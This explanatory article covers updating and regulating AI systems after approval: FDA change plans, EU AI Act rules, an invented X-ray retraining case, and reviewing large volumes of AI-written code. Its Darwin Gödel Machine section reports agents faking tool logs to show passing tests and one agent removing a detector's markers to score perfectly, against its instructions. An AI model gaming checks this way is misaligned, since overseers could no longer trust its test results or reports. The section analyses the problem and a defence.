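Whether this matters depends on the costs. Suppose that a new bearing costs $1,000, a breakdown costs $50,000, and 4 out of 40 unexplained alarms are valid. Replacing all 40 bearings costs $40,000, while ignoring the alarms costs $200,000. At these prices, the company should act on the alarms if more than one in 50 is valid, even if most are mistakes. If breakdowns were cheap, it might reasonably retrain the system to stop raising these alarms.

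The company can keep unexplained alarms out of both the training data and the regression suite until it has more evidence, which it could get by cutting open the bearings it replaces. The regression suite needs this protection because its reference answers can be wrong, as the physicists found when they rechecked GPT-6 Astra's supposed errors. If a surprise might be dangerous, the developers should still immediately stop the system from acting on it. Lifting that restriction later, if the surprise turns out to be valid, is much easier than restoring something they have trained away.

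### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators traditionally approve a fixed product. This approach does not work well for a network that its maker retrains every few months, and requiring new approval for every version would delay all updates, including repairs.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress explicitly authorized this in December 2022. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then introduce the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

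National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates this version of the guidance to 18 August 2025. An earlier version came out in December 2024. The recommendations are not binding, but a maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios, and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

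Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, must undergo a conformity assessment to show that they meet the Act's requirements. They must be checked again after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a modification is substantial if the maker did not foresee or plan it in the assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

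A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the maker determined the changes beforehand and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That does not obviously describe a network that its maker retrains in the laboratory twice a year, but such retraining seems to fall outside the definition of a substantial modification anyway if the maker planned it in the first assessment.

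In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. This replaced a different paragraph of Article 43 and left the one on substantial modification unchanged. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and its main effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

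- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, instead of 2 August 2026
- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that already come under EU safety law.

Medical devices belong to the second group, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that they will have to satisfy both the AI Act and existing device law. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A maker may therefore have a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if it has a known weakness.

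The boundary between routine and substantial changes is unclear. CERRE gives the example of an HR department that regularly retrains a program for ranking job applicants on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but the program's accuracy for different demographic groups may change. The department could also change who gets shortlisted by adjusting settings that the vendor supplied, without changing the code or training data. CERRE observes that much depends on how broadly the maker wrote the initial assessment, because a change foreseen there does not count as substantial. A maker could therefore use a vague assessment to exempt almost any change, unless regulators require makers to say how they will test each one. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

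### Retraining an X-ray model for new scanners

An invented example shows how such a plan might work. A network flags adult chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia so that radiologists read them sooner. Its developer trained it on images from one manufacturer's scanners, and two hospitals are about to switch to another brand. In a trial, the network flags only 90 of 120 pneumonia X-rays from the new scanners.

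The maker's approved plan allows for retraining on new scanners, for the same patients and the same purpose. It requires training pictures of both sick and healthy patients from every scanner, in similar proportions. Otherwise, the scanner itself could become a clue to the disease, as the hospital did in Zech and colleagues' study. The plan also sets limits before anyone has seen the results:

| Measure | Old version | Retrained version | Limit in the plan |
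|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia found, old scanners | 184 of 200 (92%) | 182 of 200 (91%) | At least 90% |
| Pneumonia found, new scanners | 90 of 120 (75%) | 109 of 120 (91%) | At least 88% |
| False alarms, old scanners | 80 of 800 (10%) | 84 of 800 (10.5%) | At most 12% |
| False alarms, new scanners | 72 of 480 (15%) | 50 of 480 (10.4%) | At most 12% |
| Old version's correct pneumonia findings lost, old scanners | – | 7 of 184 (3.8%) | At most 5% |

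The retrained version passes on every measure. But the test included only 120 pneumonia cases from the new scanners, so its true detection rate on those scanners could plausibly be from 84 to 95 per cent. A stricter plan would require the bottom of that range to exceed 88 per cent, and the maker would have to collect more X-rays.

A radiologist then notices that five of the seven lost cases came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients who are too ill to stand. The test set contains 25 pneumonia X-rays from these machines. The old version found 22 of them (88 per cent), and the retrained version finds 17 (68 per cent). The plan set no limit for portable machines, so it would permit the release, but the maker should still hold it back.

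The old version misses a quarter of the pneumonia cases on the new scanners, so keeping it everywhere would not solve the problem. As a stopgap, the maker could use the retrained version for the new scanners and the old version for all the others, after separately checking any portable machines of the new make. No patient on an old scanner would then lose a correct finding, but the maker would have to maintain two networks. It could run this arrangement in shadow mode for a few weeks, then introduce it at one hospital and follow up the patients.

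In the United States, retraining within the plan would need no new submission. Training the network to detect tuberculosis as well would be a new use, outside the plan. In the EU, once the Act's duties apply, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the first one had covered the new scanners. A hospital that fine-tuned the network on its own X-rays might take on the maker's legal duties, since anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act.

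### An approved update that upsets other systems

Another of CERRE's examples is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate when it recommends a dose of anaesthetic, and system C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. System D allocates beds, partly based on C's output. A's vendor releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor's plan covers the update, which on its own would probably not count as a substantial modification.

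But B and C may now receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. Suppose C monitors patients closely if A puts their risk above 10 per cent, and A's estimate for an 80-year-old falls from 12 to 9 per cent. C will now alert a nurse only after a larger change in the patient's heart rate, although the patient is no healthier and nobody has altered C. If C's makers chose the 10 per cent threshold to suit A's old overestimates, improving A has made C worse.

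CERRE asks who should be responsible for such a combination but doesn't settle the question. The hospital is best placed to test the whole chain, since each vendor sees only part of it. To do this, the hospital would need a regression suite that runs real patient histories through all four systems, and advance notice of vendors' updates.

### More code than people can read

Code written by AI should be easier to maintain than a network because a programmer can read and edit it line by line, but the amount of code makes this difficult. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* ("Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September"; Montoro, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before its shares went on sale. The prospectus gives the 90% figure and states that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the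 third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves. The prospectus does not define a contribution or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes.

Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and can carefully review 300 lines an hour. At 45 times that output, each day's work is 4,500 lines and would take 15 hours to review. Engineers in this position have to skim the code, skip some of it or let a program check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. It also reports that programmers and their tools submitted about a billion sets of changes to GitHub, the largest host of software projects, in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

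Code that nobody has read is still much less opaque than a network, because an engineer can read the part that fails. But the reason for writing that part may be recorded only in the request and the record of the session, if anyone kept them.

### Is AI-written code harder to maintain?

Code can pass its tests and still burden the people who maintain it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review changes written by AI agents up to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Unlike a human contributor, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so the study probably understates what they could do with a reviewer's help.

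Markus Borg and colleagues tested maintainability more directly in *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the resulting code without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the code they started from had been written with AI. This is good evidence that using AI does not always make code harder to maintain. But the participants who used AI wrote the code with its help and could see what went into it, which is different from approving thousands of lines written by an agent.

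The agents have also improved since. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself*, as quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and "roughly at parity" by June 2026, judged by whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it. Staff did not all agree, and they work for the company that sells Claude, though they do have to work with the code.

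Maintenance includes work besides programming, such as investigating a problem and deciding what to do about it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, grades models on its staff's regular tasks, by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65 per cent in October 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee. These were mostly research and design tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about maintaining software. Still, when work meets about two thirds of the requirements, whoever receives it has to find out which ones it doesn't meet.

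### An agent that rewrote its own code

Reviewers who cannot read everything rely on evidence such as test results, and an AI may produce that evidence too. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own source code. It takes its name partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier idea of a Gödel machine, a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a trial:

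1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. A language model studies the agent's failures on programming tasks and proposes a change, which the agent makes to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a selection of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. The language model's weights never changed. The improvements, such as better ways to view and edit files, were all in the ordinary code around the model, so people could read the changes.

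In some runs, however, an agent that should have used a separate tool to run its tests never did. Instead, the language model wrote text that looked like the tool's log and showed the tests passing. The false log became part of the agent's context, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

The researchers tried to fix this by giving the system the goal of reducing false logs. They scored each agent using markers that showed whether a tool had really run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. The detector then found no false logs because it could no longer recognise them.

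The researchers could find out what happened because they had kept every version and could compare the code from before and after the change. A reviewer who saw only the score would have concluded that the problem was solved. Engineers can prevent this particular trick by running the tests in a separate program and keeping its log where the agent cannot edit it, though they would still have to choose good tests.

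### Letting AI check AI

The AI abilities that produce too much code can also help people maintain it. An AI can explain an old program that nobody remembers, write the missing documentation and tests, and read 4,500 lines without tiring. If someone can state exactly what a program must do, an AI can also write a computer-checkable proof that the program does it, as Claude did for 123 libraries.

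Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws. AI can also take on repairs that people had put off. WinBuzzer reports that one Anthropic engineer used Claude to make more than 800 fixes for persistent errors in the service that lets other programs use its models, and that the error rate fell by a factor of 1,000. The drop in the error rate is better evidence than a count of lines of code because it measures how the service behaves. But a fix that only stopped the software from reporting an error would also lower the rate, so an engineer would also want to know whether more requests succeeded.

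An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. When Richter and Papadakis had a model write ten programs for the same task, all ten were sometimes wrong in the same way. Epoch found that models tended to prefer their own output to better human work. A reviewer model from a different company may help, but models trained on similar text could still make similar mistakes.

Engineers can plant known bugs to measure how well a reviewer performs, even if they don't understand how it works. If they hide 50 in the code and the reviewer finds 40, it catches about 80 per cent. If it also finds 120 bugs that nobody planted, the code probably had about 150 such bugs (120 ÷ 0.8), of which 30 remain. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted bugs are easier to spot than the real ones, which is likely if the engineers plant only the kinds of mistake they already know about.
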